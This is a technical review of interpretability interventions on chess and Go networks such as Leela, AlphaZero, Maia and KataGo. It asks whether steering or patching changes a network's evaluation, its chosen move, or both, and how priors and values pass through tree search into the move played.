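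The calculation also shows why the value head gives forgotten puzzles an appreciable chance of a win. The policy still assigns the winning move an average probability of 16.9%, and that move supplies 12.8 of the 23.0 points in the average over the moves. Most of the rest comes from moves that Stockfish scores as level or nearly level, after which the value head still gives some chance of winning. Every move contributes to the value in proportion to its probability, even when the network fails the puzzle because it ranks another move above the winning one.

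This close fit is odd, because the value head learned from games played with search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it nearly always settled on the winning move. A value head that accurately predicted the results of such games would give these positions a win probability much closer to 75.6% than to 21.6%. More likely, both heads lack the same information about the position. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training, in which case training could not have corrected either head on them.

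### One puzzle in detail

Two averages over thousands of puzzles can be close even when the numbers for individual puzzles differ. In Lichess puzzle DsaGi, Black can sacrifice a rook by capturing on g4 with check, which wins material by force. The policy gives this capture 88% at one of the middle layers and 61% one layer before the end, but only 12.14% in the final output, where the top move is a rook check on f1 with 40.43%. The table gives the policy's probability for each leading move and the value head's output after that move, from Black's point of view.

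| Move | Policy | Win | Draw | Loss | Contribution to Black's win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4, check | 12.14% | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 11.9 points |
| Rook to f1, check | 40.43% | 0.8% | 25.6% | 73.6% | 0.3 points |
| Rook to h1 | 23.00% | 0.9% | 35.8% | 63.3% | 0.2 points |
| King to g7 | 8.01% | 0.6% | 8.9% | 90.5% | under 0.1 points |

Whether the value head disagrees with the policy depends on which position it evaluates. At the puzzle position, it gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning and a 72.4% chance of losing. The heads seem to agree here, since the policy does not choose the winning move and the value head does not predict a win. But the value head gives 97.9% after one of the two rook moves and 0.8% after the other, and this comparison contradicts the policy.

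The value head's outputs are also inconsistent here. Adding up the contributions of all 23 legal moves gives Black a win probability of about 12.5%, nearly three times the direct output of 4.5%. The direct output is too low even for a player who finds the capture only one time in eight. The value head is probably wrong about the alternatives too. It predicts that Black will usually lose after either of the other two rook moves, but Stockfish scores both positions as almost exactly level.

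Sandmann and colleagues give full figures for six forgotten puzzles, including DsaGi. In all six, the direct win probability is lower than the contribution of the winning move alone. The gap is largest in the puzzle described earlier in which a queen sacrifice and a quiet pawn move are almost tied, where the sacrifice alone contributes 35.7 points but the direct output is 8.3%. Over all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the average gap is only 1.4 points. Either these six examples are unusual, or many puzzles have similar gaps that are cancelled in the average by gaps in the opposite direction.

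Gaps of this size matter when judging an intervention. Suppose a researcher changed the activations at the DsaGi position so that the capture's probability returned to 61%, while the direct win probability stayed at 4.5%. If the values after each move also stayed the same, the average over the moves would rise to about 60%, and its gap from the direct output would grow from 8 points to about 55. Swapping the probabilities of the rook moves to f1 and h1 would also make a different move the top choice, but would change the average by less than a tenth of a point.

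## When has an intervention changed the evaluation but not the move?

The clearest published case comes from *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (ICML 2026), which altered how a chess transformer represented pins. This often changed the model's predicted values but rarely its recommended move. The model, however, has no separate value and policy heads.

### A chess model with one kind of output

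In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained this model to imitate Stockfish 16's evaluations. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to assess each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of a player's chance of winning after a move. The largest model has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes a position and one candidate move as input, and outputs a probability distribution over that move's win chance, divided into 128 equal buckets from 0% to 100%.

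The program runs the model once for each legal move to work out the average win chance, then plays the move with the highest average. It does no search, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

This model has only one output, so its evaluation and its choice of move come from the same numbers, and a disagreement between heads cannot explain why one changes without the other. Suppose an intervention lowers the values of three moves from 54.0%, 51.5% and 47.0% to 51.1%, 48.4% and 44.2%. The evaluation falls by about three points, but the first move is still the best because all three values fell by about the same amount. It is hard to produce the reverse effect in this model, where the move changes but the evaluation does not. A new top move requires at least one move's value to change, so the evaluation can stay almost constant only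 if the leading moves were nearly tied.

### What happened to the pins

In an absolute pin, a piece stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen, and may not leave the line because that would expose the king. A linear probe detected these pins in the model's activations much better than three baselines: a probe on the plain board description, one on an untrained copy of the model, and one fitted to random labels. The pin study then built a direction from the difference in average activations and shifted the activations along it.

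The intervention changed the model's value prediction. The researchers counted how often the predicted value moved to a different bucket, then scored each legal move to see whether the recommended move had also changed. According to the abstract, which gives no figure for either rate, the bucket changed much more often than the recommended move.

Any weak intervention should produce some gap between these rates, whatever it represents. Each bucket is 0.78 percentage points wide, which is less than a tenth of a pawn in a level position by the formula Ruoss and colleagues use to convert Stockfish's scores. If a value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bucket, a shift of 0.4 percentage points moves it into another bucket about half the time. The same shift cannot change the recommended move if the best move leads by two percentage points, even if it affects only that move.

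If the study counted changes in the most probable bucket, the threshold could be lower still. Ruoss and colleagues trained the model on targets that spread probability over neighbouring buckets. When the correct value lies in the middle of a bucket, that bucket gets about 50% and each neighbour about 23%. When it lies on a boundary, the two nearest buckets get about 41% each, and a tiny change in the activations can switch which one is more probable.

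The rules of chess also limit how much the network's representation of a pin can affect its choice of move. If the player to move has a pinned piece, the most direct consequence is that some moves are illegal. The program considers only legal moves, so weakening the representation of the pin cannot make those moves available. The pin can still matter in other ways, for example because a pinned knight cannot recapture on a square it seems to defend, but these consequences will affect the choice between the leading moves in only some positions.

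### The placebo direction

The pin study also tested a placebo direction for the broader property that a king and a sliding piece (bishop, rook or queen) stand on one line. Every absolute pin has this property, but so do many positions without a pin, such as those with two pieces between them. At the same magnitude, the placebo direction had a larger effect than the pin direction, although the two were nearly orthogonal.

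The result makes it difficult to attribute the changed values to pins. If the model's evaluation relied on a specific pin signal, and the pin direction captured it, that direction should change the value more than a direction for mere alignment does. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, so the placebo did not work simply because it contained most of the pin direction. Near-orthogonality does not show that the model treats the two properties separately, because even random directions in the model's 1,024-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.03, and later layers can combine orthogonal directions into one estimate of danger to the king.

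Researchers studying Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves, had interpreted one of its attention heads as a detector of knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. *fork around and find out part 3* reports that their earlier causal evidence was misleading. In tests on purpose-built positions, the head mainly suppressed pointless knight moves. Forks had activated a mechanism with a wider function, and pins may have done the same in the searchless model.

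### Why did the recommended move stay the same?

One possible reason is that the model uses pins to evaluate positions but not to choose between moves. The counts of changed buckets and moves fit this explanation, but the placebo result is evidence against it, because the effect on the evaluation was not specific to pins. In both the 270-million-parameter model and a 9-million-parameter version, the probe worked best at one layer and the intervention had its largest effect at another, so a layer where pins are easy to detect may not be one where changing them has much effect.

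In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) also probed the large model, testing for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Their probes reached up to about 85% accuracy in early layers but usually 50% to 65% by layer 15. They made no interventions, so the decline doesn't show that the output ignores these concepts. The later layers may have turned them into something closer to an evaluation of the candidate move, which a probe for the original concept would miss.

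Large margins between moves could also explain why the moves didn't change, but Ruoss and colleagues give some reason to doubt that such margins are the norm. The top move of their 9-million-parameter model matched Stockfish's first choice in about 63% of positions, and the rank correlation between the model's ordering of moves and Stockfish's was only about 0.26, where 1 would mean identical orders. This suggests that many moves have values too close for the model to separate reliably. But much of the disagreement may be among poor moves that the model would never choose, so the correlation is weak evidence about the gap between the top two moves.

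The results also depend on which positions are tested. In a clearly won position, several moves can share the highest value bucket. Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which the model could force mate in three moves but chose a mate in five, because both had the maximum value. In such a position, a slight disturbance could change the top move without visibly changing the evaluation. The same intervention would therefore change more moves in a sample with many such positions than in a sample of tense middlegames.

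The pin direction might also have moved the values only because any push of that size would have. The pin study lists random-direction controls among the kinds of evidence that can overstate an effect on behaviour, which suggests that the pin direction did outperform random ones. That test is easy to pass, because later layers may respond weakly to most directions in the activation space, while a direction computed from real positions is likely to be among those they do respond to. The alignment direction also outperformed random ones.

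The most likely explanation combines parts of these. The pin direction probably changed some broader signal about lines and kings, which raised or lowered the values of most moves together. Because the buckets were narrow, small changes were enough to move values into different buckets, but they were seldom enough to reorder the leading moves. If so, the study is good evidence that values can change while the recommended move stays the same, but it is weak evidence about what the model does with pins.

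The way the direction was built may have favoured this outcome. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show that steering with a difference of averages can fail to change a network's choice. They trained a small network to reach a goal on a grid by either an upper or a lower route, then tried to steer it toward the upper one. Steering with the difference in average activations between upper-route and lower-route walks hardly changed the probability of the upper route, which went from 0.43 to 0.41. Steering with a direction computed from the gradient of the action probabilities raised it to 0.82.

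At the fork, the network receives the same input whichever route it then takes, so its activations are identical and the difference between them is zero. The only differences come from squares it reaches after choosing. The pin direction was not zero and compared positions rather than routes, but it also described a player's situation without using any information about which move is better.

Poupart and colleagues also fitted gradient-based vectors to chess puzzles with forks, pins and skewers, using Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of players rated about 1500. These vectors made the solution about 1.5 times as likely on average. This result makes it less plausible that tactical motifs such as pins can influence only a chess network's evaluation. It does not contradict the pin study, because it concerns a different network and vectors fitted to the correct moves.

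### How far the result carries over to two heads

AlphaZero and Leela can also play from values alone if a program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Ruoss and colleagues compared this with playing from the policy alone, with no further search in either case.

| Network | Output used | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
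| AlphaZero | Policy | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Leela | Policy | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value | 2418 | 95.9% |

The pin result should carry over best to play that chooses moves by comparing the values of the resulting positions. If a researcher added the same direction to the activations for the position after each legal move, all the values could shift together without changing the order of the moves, as in the searchless model.

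The pin study is weaker evidence about the policy head. In the searchless model, one move can overtake another only if its value does, but a policy head's ranking of moves is not tied to the values in this way. The study therefore makes evaluation-only effects plausible in a two-headed network but cannot show how common they are.

There are few, if any, published cases from two-headed networks, because researchers have measured most interventions on them by their effect on the policy. Jenner and colleagues, and later Sandmann and colleagues, measured how activation patching in Leela changed the log-odds of the correct move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the patching to longer sequences of moves, again analysing only Leela's policy. Maia-3 outputs win, draw and loss probabilities as well as a policy, but *fork around and find out part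 2* reports the effect of ablations on the logit of the forking move. Any of these interventions might have changed the evaluation more than the move.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) come close to a direct test in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They decomposed the layers of BT4, a larger Leela network, into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Two features in the last layer seem to represent the evaluation itself. One tends to be active on every square when the network predicts a value above 0.8, and the other when it predicts a value below −0.8. In the samples they checked, the first feature's activity matched its description 89.9% of the time and the second's 83.1%. The first was active in only 41.6% of the cases where its description applied, so it is not the network's only signal of a winning position.

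Steering these two features should change the evaluation far more than the policy, which makes them good candidates for changing the evaluation but not the move. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), BT4 has the Chessformer design, whose value head averages the trunk's activations over the squares. If a feature adds the same vector to all 64 squares, averaging leaves that vector intact, but the feature affects the order of the moves only indirectly. Lin and colleagues define a feature's effect on the output as the change in a move's probability, so they measure the output that these features should affect least.

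### Evaluations of altered Go positions

Research on KataGo, a strong open-source Go program with policy and value outputs, has the opposite limitation. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) examined which combinations of stones determine KataGo's evaluation by changing the board rather than the activations. In each position they selected five white and five black stones, removed every possible subset of the ten, and recorded the log-odds of a White win on all 1,024 resulting boards.

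From these they calculated how much a group of stones contributes beyond its parts. For two stones the formula is

I(1, 2) = v(both) − v(only 1) − v(only 2) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of a White win. If v is 0 with neither stone on the board, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 1.1 with both, then the stones add 0.6 by working together. The same alternating sum extends to larger groups. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for effects that appear when *any* stone of a group is present. In their first analysis, 80% to 85% of all possible combinations had a negligible effect, so relatively few patterns account for the evaluation.

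As the numbers of white and black stones became more unequal, the average log-odds levelled off, which made the evaluation seem to depend on large, complicated patterns. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training games, in which the two sides always have similar numbers of stones. They corrected for it by subtracting a typical score for each degree of imbalance, after which more than 90% of combinations had only small effects. The network has learned this flattening, so using log-odds does not prevent it.

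Professional players then helped to interpret 50 groups of stones and could make sense of many of the scores. In one game, a group contributed less to White's advantage once it included a particular white stone, and the players agreed that this stone had been a low-value move. Other scores baffled them. One group of three stones favoured White by 1.00, while another, which shared two of those stones, favoured Black by 1.15.

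These results don't show how the patterns affect KataGo's choice of move, because Zhou and colleagues left out the policy and the search to keep the explanation simple. Removing a stone also opens a point where someone can play and can change which groups are in danger, so the best move may change along with the evaluation. The judgement that a stone was a wasted move is based on its contribution to a later position. In the experiments that measured how many combinations matter, KataGo generated the positions by playing both sides, and a stone that looks redundant afterwards may have been useful when KataGo chose it.

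*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) compares boards on which a group of stones forms a closed ring with minimally altered boards on which the ring is broken or incomplete. Many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently, even without search. If the top move stayed the same, that would not by itself show that the ring affects only the evaluation. Breaking the ring may change which move saves or captures the group, but it may also leave the same move best, and then a policy that responds correctly to the ring would keep its choice.

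## When has an intervention changed the move, and what happened to the evaluation?

Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela toward riskier play, and it solved hundreds of chess puzzles it had previously failed. This is good evidence that an intervention on a concept can change the top move. The effect on the evaluation is unknown, because they counted solved puzzles and reported the value head's outputs only for the unsteered network. Other experiments that changed a chess network's move probabilities also leave this effect unknown.

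### From a preference for safe moves to a steering vector

In a forgotten puzzle, a middle layer of Leela ranks the winning move first, but the final output ranks another move first, usually a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They tested this with their measure of concept preference, which is the average change in a Stockfish term across the legal moves, weighted by the policy's probability for each move. Suppose three legal moves change the safety of the player's own king by +20, 0 and −10 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the policy gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The preference for king safety is then 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 centipawns.

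They measured these preferences for every layer's policy on 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. Later layers put increasing weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. This pattern fits the suspicion that the later layers' preference for safety causes Leela to drop the winning moves, but doesn't show it.

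For a causal test, they used the gradient of this preference as a steering vector, which they calculated without the value head. In the example, the moves' effects on king safety differ from the average of 8 by +12, −8 and −18. Multiplying these differences by the moves' probabilities gives weights of +6, −2.4 and −3.6 for the gradients of the three logits. A small step along the weighted sum of these gradients makes the policy favour moves that protect the king.

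Sandmann and colleagues averaged this gradient over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares to get one vector of 768 numbers for each concept and layer. They then added a multiple of that vector to the activations on every square. At a strength α of −0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation and points away from the concept.

### What steering did to the moves

Steering against "opponent threats" at layer 13 (counting from 0), the second-to-last layer, gave the best results. Stockfish's threats term covers dangers such as hanging pieces and pawns that can safely attack a more valuable piece. With a negative α, the policy gives less weight to reducing such threats against the player.

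The test set contained 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the policy's top move was correct at each of the player's turns, or if the line ended in checkmate. Without steering, Leela solved 88.6%. Sandmann and colleagues chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. With steering, Leela solved an average of 92.4% of the test puzzles. When they also chose the concept and layer on the first half, the average was 92.3%. They selected a safety-related concept in every split, and in 180 of the 200 they selected opponent threats at layer 13.

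With the steering strength fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. Steering therefore changed the top move in at least 648 puzzles, and probably more, because this count leaves out puzzles where one wrong move replaced another. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it.

On the 10,000 puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519 gained puzzles, these percentages imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer had solved, so nearly half of the gains came from the second group. Steering cannot have worked on that group simply by restoring a solution that a middle layer had found. It may have made the policy more likely to sacrifice and give check in general, which would help because puzzle solutions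 often require such moves. The 129 lost puzzles are consistent with this, and Sandmann and colleagues note that not every puzzle benefits from a weaker preference for safety.

Steering near the start of the network worked almost as well. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king at layer 2 raised the solve rate to 92.1%, though the network failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its value without steering through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared only in the last layer. The early change therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the last layer's suppression of the winning move.

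### Was the safety concept responsible?

As a control, Sandmann and colleagues steered with 50 random vectors, choosing the best strength for each in the same way. Steering with the vectors for opponent threats, own threats and the opponent's king vulnerability gave higher solve rates than the random average at every layer, and the best rates were between 91.8% and 92.4%. Steering against the safety of the player's own king helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%. Random vectors are an easy control to beat, as in the pin study, and especially here because the concept vectors come from the policy's gradient.

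The other Stockfish concepts are a fairer comparison because their vectors come from the same kind of gradient. Many also improved on the random average, but by less than the safety concepts and less consistently across layers. Part of the effect may therefore come from pushing the policy along almost any gradient that favours tactical moves.

A concept could also just mark a type of move. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any vector that promotes such moves should help, whatever it represents. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves in a position. Concepts that marked a move type more strongly tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for forgotten puzzles recovered at layer 13.

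They then fitted a line to this relationship using the 27 concepts not related to safety. The two threat concepts and the opponent's king vulnerability were above the line by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation, so these three are probably not just markers for a single move type. Own king safety was only slightly above the line, so the case for it is much weaker. The check also scores each concept by the one move type it marks best, which could underrate a concept that marks several.

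### What might have happened to the value?

Steering at layer 13 changes the activations before the two heads branch off, and the added vector is large, so the value head's output almost certainly changed. The reported results do not show how much or in which direction.

In the Bellman calculation for forgotten puzzles, the solution has an average probability of 16.9% without steering, and the average over the moves gives the player a 23.0% chance of winning. Suppose steering raised the solution's probability to 50% and reduced the other moves' probabilities in proportion. If the values after each move stayed the same, the average would rise to about 44%, and the estimate from a value head consistent with the steered policy would rise by a similar amount. If the estimate instead stayed at its original 21.6%, this would be a move-only effect, but only because steering had made the two heads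 inconsistent.

Each puzzle has one clearly winning move, so a player who becomes more likely to choose it should expect better results. Puzzles are therefore a poor place to look for interventions that change the move but not the evaluation while leaving both heads accurate.

The missing values would also help explain why steering worked. If steering restored information about the winning line, the predicted chance of winning should rise at the puzzle position in the puzzles it recovered. If it only made the policy favor risky moves, there is less reason to expect this rise, and unsound sacrifices should also become more likely.

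Sandmann and colleagues changed the move by taking only the policy from the second-last layer, a setup in which the value could not change. The solution became the top move in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles and stopped being the top move in 23.3% of the puzzles that Leela normally solves. This meets the definition of a move-only effect, but only because of how they connected the heads.

### Interventions on look-ahead

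In an early causal test of how Leela chooses moves, Jenner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network represents later moves in a puzzle's solution. Replacing the activations on the square where the player's second move would land with those from a corrupted position had an unusually large effect. They also found attention heads that pass information from that square back to the square where the first move lands.

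Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern in forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting the attention entry between these two squares in one head had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that one entry reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the patching to longer lines and identified more heads of this kind. Sandmann and colleagues tested four of these heads on forgotten puzzles and found clear effects for two and none for the other two. In puzzles where the second-to-last layer had ranked the correct move first and patching had detected look-ahead, cutting the entry in the original head and in one of Cruz's heads displaced that move from first place 44.4% of the time. Cutting each head's other most-attended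 entry did so 7.5% of the time.

These interventions convincingly change the move, at least in the policy read one layer before the end. The experiments used the value only to select corrupted positions, each of which had to lower v by more than 0.1. Copying every activation from such a position would therefore change both outputs. But the experiments copied one square at a time and recorded only the policy, so the squares that carry look-ahead information might matter just as much to the value.

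### A checkmate that depended on a pawn

Lin and colleagues intervened on individual features of BT4, the larger Leela network, and measured how move probabilities changed. In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7.

One feature in the first layer detects the player's own pawns. Lin and colleagues removed its contribution on g2, where White has a pawn that seems irrelevant to the checkmate. The checkmate's probability rose to 90.6% and the pawn capture's fell to 1.2%. In log-odds, the checkmate went from 0.2 behind the pawn capture to 4.3 ahead. Taking the g2 pawn off the board had almost the same effect, raising the checkmate's probability to 91.7%.

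They propose that the g2 pawn makes the queen appear protected and White's defence secure, which leads the network to overvalue cautious moves. To test part of this explanation, they suppressed a related feature for queen exchanges, and the checkmate's probability rose by only 3.6 percentage points. The increase is in the direction their explanation predicts, but it accounts for little of the original change.

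Lin and colleagues do not report the value after the intervention, and the better move does not show whether it rose or fell. Removing the feature should make the network represent White as a pawn short, which would normally lower the value. But the policy also switches to a move that wins immediately, which should raise the value unless it was already close to its maximum.

Their measurements suggest that changes to the policy are often specific to one move. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features, falling to 1.6% where the network strongly preferred one move. Steering a feature that matters to only one move will usually change the moves' ranking more than a shift common to all of them would. This comparison does not establish whether the value head uses the same features.

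### Training a vector on the correct moves

Poupart and colleagues derived steering vectors directly from the moves they wanted a network to play. They took 40 puzzles each for forks, pins and skewers, and gave Maia-1500 a reward of 1 for the solution and 0 for any other move. Each vector is the average gradient of the expected reward. In new puzzles, one vector alone made the solution 1.5 times as likely, and all three together made it about 2.2 times as likely. Results were similar for networks trained on the games of weaker and stronger human players.

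They set each vector's strength to change the policy by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. They set no comparable limit for the value, so two vectors with equal effects on the policy could have had very different effects on the evaluation. Their score was the log-probability of the solution, which can improve without changing the top move.

Steering only the first of Maia's six blocks improved the average log-probability by 0.42, compared with 0.15 for the last block and 0.09 for the policy head. A vector added inside the policy head cannot affect a value head, so the most effective interventions were among those that could also have changed the evaluation. Moves can still be improved without changing the trunk, since Jiao and colleagues greatly improved Maia-2 by retraining its policy head. A single fixed vector may be too crude an adjustment that late in the network.

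In Poupart and colleagues' grid experiment, by contrast, neither route to the goal is much better than the other. When steering made the upper route the usual choice, the average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps. A value head whose prediction stayed the same after steering would therefore have been nearly right, but the experiment did not measure any such prediction.

### Strategic concepts in AlphaZero

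Schut and colleagues tested whether amplifying a concept makes AlphaZero play moves that suit it. Their vectors came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess positions grouped by theme, with 100 positions per theme and a set of acceptable moves for each. They changed the activations z with

z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖w‖)w

where w is the concept direction, and α and β control the size of the change. They then counted how often the policy's top move was among the acceptable ones. Amplification could improve this rate, and directions that identified their concept more accurately in new positions improved it more.

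The formula also shrinks the original activations, z. Schut and colleagues found that β = 0.01 worked best overall. With that value and α = 0.5, the intervention halves z and adds a vector 0.5% as long as the original z. The shrinking alone could affect both heads when applied in the trunk. It is the same for every direction, so it does not easily explain why the more accurate directions worked better, though different concepts were also tested on different positions.

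Schut and colleagues state that this experiment concerned "only the policy output, not the value". They intervened at two layers of the trunk, where the intervention could have changed the value, and at one layer of the policy head, where it could not. They did not report whether the trunk interventions changed the value. They had also found directions for the same strategic concepts in the value head, and these were about as accurate as the ones in the policy head, ordering 92% of test comparisons correctly compared with 90%.

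Schut and colleagues tested the new concepts they discovered in AlphaZero by training an earlier version of the network on positions illustrating each concept and measuring how often its top move then matched AlphaZero's. They did not apply the amplification test to these concepts. Their results show that examples of a concept can teach a network which moves to play, but do not isolate the effect of the concept's direction on either head.

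### How much evidence is there for move-only effects?

| Study | Intervention | Output scored | Value reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandmann and colleagues | Steering Leela with Stockfish concepts | Puzzles solved by the top moves | No |
| Jenner and colleagues | Patching squares and cutting attention in Leela | Log-odds of the correct move | No |
| Cruz | Patching longer lines in Leela | Policy | No |
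| Lin and colleagues | Steering single features in BT4 | Probability of a move | No |
| Poupart and colleagues | Steering Maia toward puzzle solutions | Log-probability of the solution | No |
| Schut and colleagues | Amplifying strategic concepts in AlphaZero | Acceptable top moves | No |

None of these studies establishes that intervening on a concept can change the move without changing the evaluation, and none rules it out. The interventions can change the policy, often by a lot, but they may also have changed the evaluation in every case where they reached the trunk. Du's 2023 study of how the Go network Leela Zero reads ladders, long sequences of forced moves around a threatened group, also used the logit lens, though according to Sandmann and colleagues it did so only to measure divergence. Comparing layers in this way doesn't alter a concept, so it can't settle the question either.

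The designs of the policy and value heads still give some reason to expect interventions that change the move but not the evaluation. Lin and colleagues found that in BT4's last layer, almost all of the influence they measured on a move comes from its starting and target squares. When one feature in that layer is active, it is on the target square of the top move 99.2% of the time. Adding this feature on the target square of a nearly equal rival move could therefore make that move the top choice. The evaluation might change little, since a value head combines information from all 64 squares, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

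## How does a changed prior or value pass through tree search into the move played?

An AlphaZero-style engine normally plays the move its search has visited most, so an intervention affects play only if it changes how the search distributes its visits. Priors and values both influence that distribution, and their relative influence depends on the node budget. An intervention can therefore change either the policy head's top move or the move played without changing the other.

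### The selection rule

At each position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average of the value estimates for all the positions the search has reached below the move (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*), from the point of view of the player choosing the move. P(s,a) is the prior, N(s,a) is the move's visit count, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term.

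The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. Each visit to a move increases the term's denominator, which lowers the move's score. Visits to other moves slowly raise the square root, so the search eventually tries a neglected move with a non-zero prior again, unless its value is far below that of the other moves.

According to Sandmann and colleagues, Leela makes two changes that matter for interventions: its c grows slowly with visits, and its default settings divide the policy head's logits by 1.359 before the search uses them. An intervention that shifts the policy head's log-odds between two moves by 1 therefore shifts the log-odds of their priors by only 0.74.

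### Two moves at three budgets

Suppose a position has two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.0, and move B has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.2. The values stay fixed however often the search visits the moves, and c is 1.5. Because the search always picks the higher score, the two scores stay close together. Setting them equal and ignoring the +1 gives the share of visits that each move receives. If N is the total number of visits and x is B's share, then

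1.2 / (1 − x) = 0.2√N + 0.3 / x

| Simulations | Share of A | Share of B | Played move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69% | 31% | A |
| 100 | 47% | 53% | B |
| 1,600 | 14% | 86% | B |

Now suppose B originally had the prior of 0.8 and an intervention swapped the two priors. Before the intervention, the engine would play B with any number of simulations. The swap makes A the policy head's top move, and the engine now plays A with 16 simulations but still plays B with 100 or 1,600.

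Setting x to one half gives the budget at which B overtakes A:

N = [2c(P_A − P_B) / (Q_B − Q_A)]²

| Prior of A | Prior of B | Value lead of B | B overtakes A at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81 simulations |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 36 simulations |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 144 simulations |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 324 simulations |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 8,100 simulations |

Keeping the +1 lowers the first figure from 81 to about 77, so the approximation is good enough here. The second row shows an intervention that raises B's prior from 0.2 to 0.3. A is still the top move, but the played move changes from A to B at budgets between 36 and 81. A researcher who recorded only the top move would miss this effect.

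The number of simulations needed to overturn a prior grows with the square of the gap in priors and shrinks with the square of the gap in values. A few hundred simulations can overturn a strong prior if another move is clearly better. When two moves are worth almost the same, an intervention that changes only the prior can still determine the move played after thousands of simulations, although the choice then makes little difference to the result.

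### Search as a compromise between prior and value

The same calculation works for any number of moves. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the visit shares approximate the probabilities y that maximise

Σₐ q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(P‖y)

Here q(a) is the search's value for move a, and KL(P‖y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and y. The first term rewards visits to high-value moves, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The weight λ is c√N divided by the sum of the number of visits and the number of legal moves, so for large N it is roughly c/√N. In the two-move example, λ falls from about 0.33 at 16 simulations to 0.04 at 1,600.

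The solution is

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number that makes the shares add up to one. It is also the common score toward which the selection rule pushes every move. With 100 simulations and λ = 0.15, α is about 0.256, which gives A a share of 0.12/0.256, or 47%, and B the remaining 53%.

The formula treats the values as known, but a real search is still estimating them. Even for a fixed y, the bound that Grill and colleagues prove is loose when there are few simulations. With 35 legal moves, it allows a move's visit share to differ from y by up to 25 percentage points after 100 simulations and 2 points after 1,600.

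Visit counts can also lag behind the values. If the search finds late that a neglected move wins, that move's Q rises at once, but the move needs many more visits to overtake the leader. Grill and colleagues tested how much this lag matters with MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version that used y in place of visit shares did much better with five simulations per move, but the two versions performed similarly from about 24 simulations. So in a small search, an intervention could change Q without changing the move played.

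A different selection rule could also turn the same change in the network into a different move. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares rules in chess and 9×9 Go using the same networks. One rule matched or beat another at most simulation budgets, but not at 8 or 24. The paper used the same settings at every budget and attributes such differences partly to tuning, so the result is weak evidence about which rule is better. But it suggests that the effect of an intervention will depend on the search settings as well as on the network.

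### Changing the root or changing every position

A search runs the network once for the root and once for each new position it reaches. A researcher can intervene in the first run only, or in all of them.

| Output changed | At the root only | At every position |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Changes which of the available moves the search tries | Also changes which replies and later moves it tries |
| Value | Has almost no effect on the choice of move | Changes Q, and can reorder the moves |

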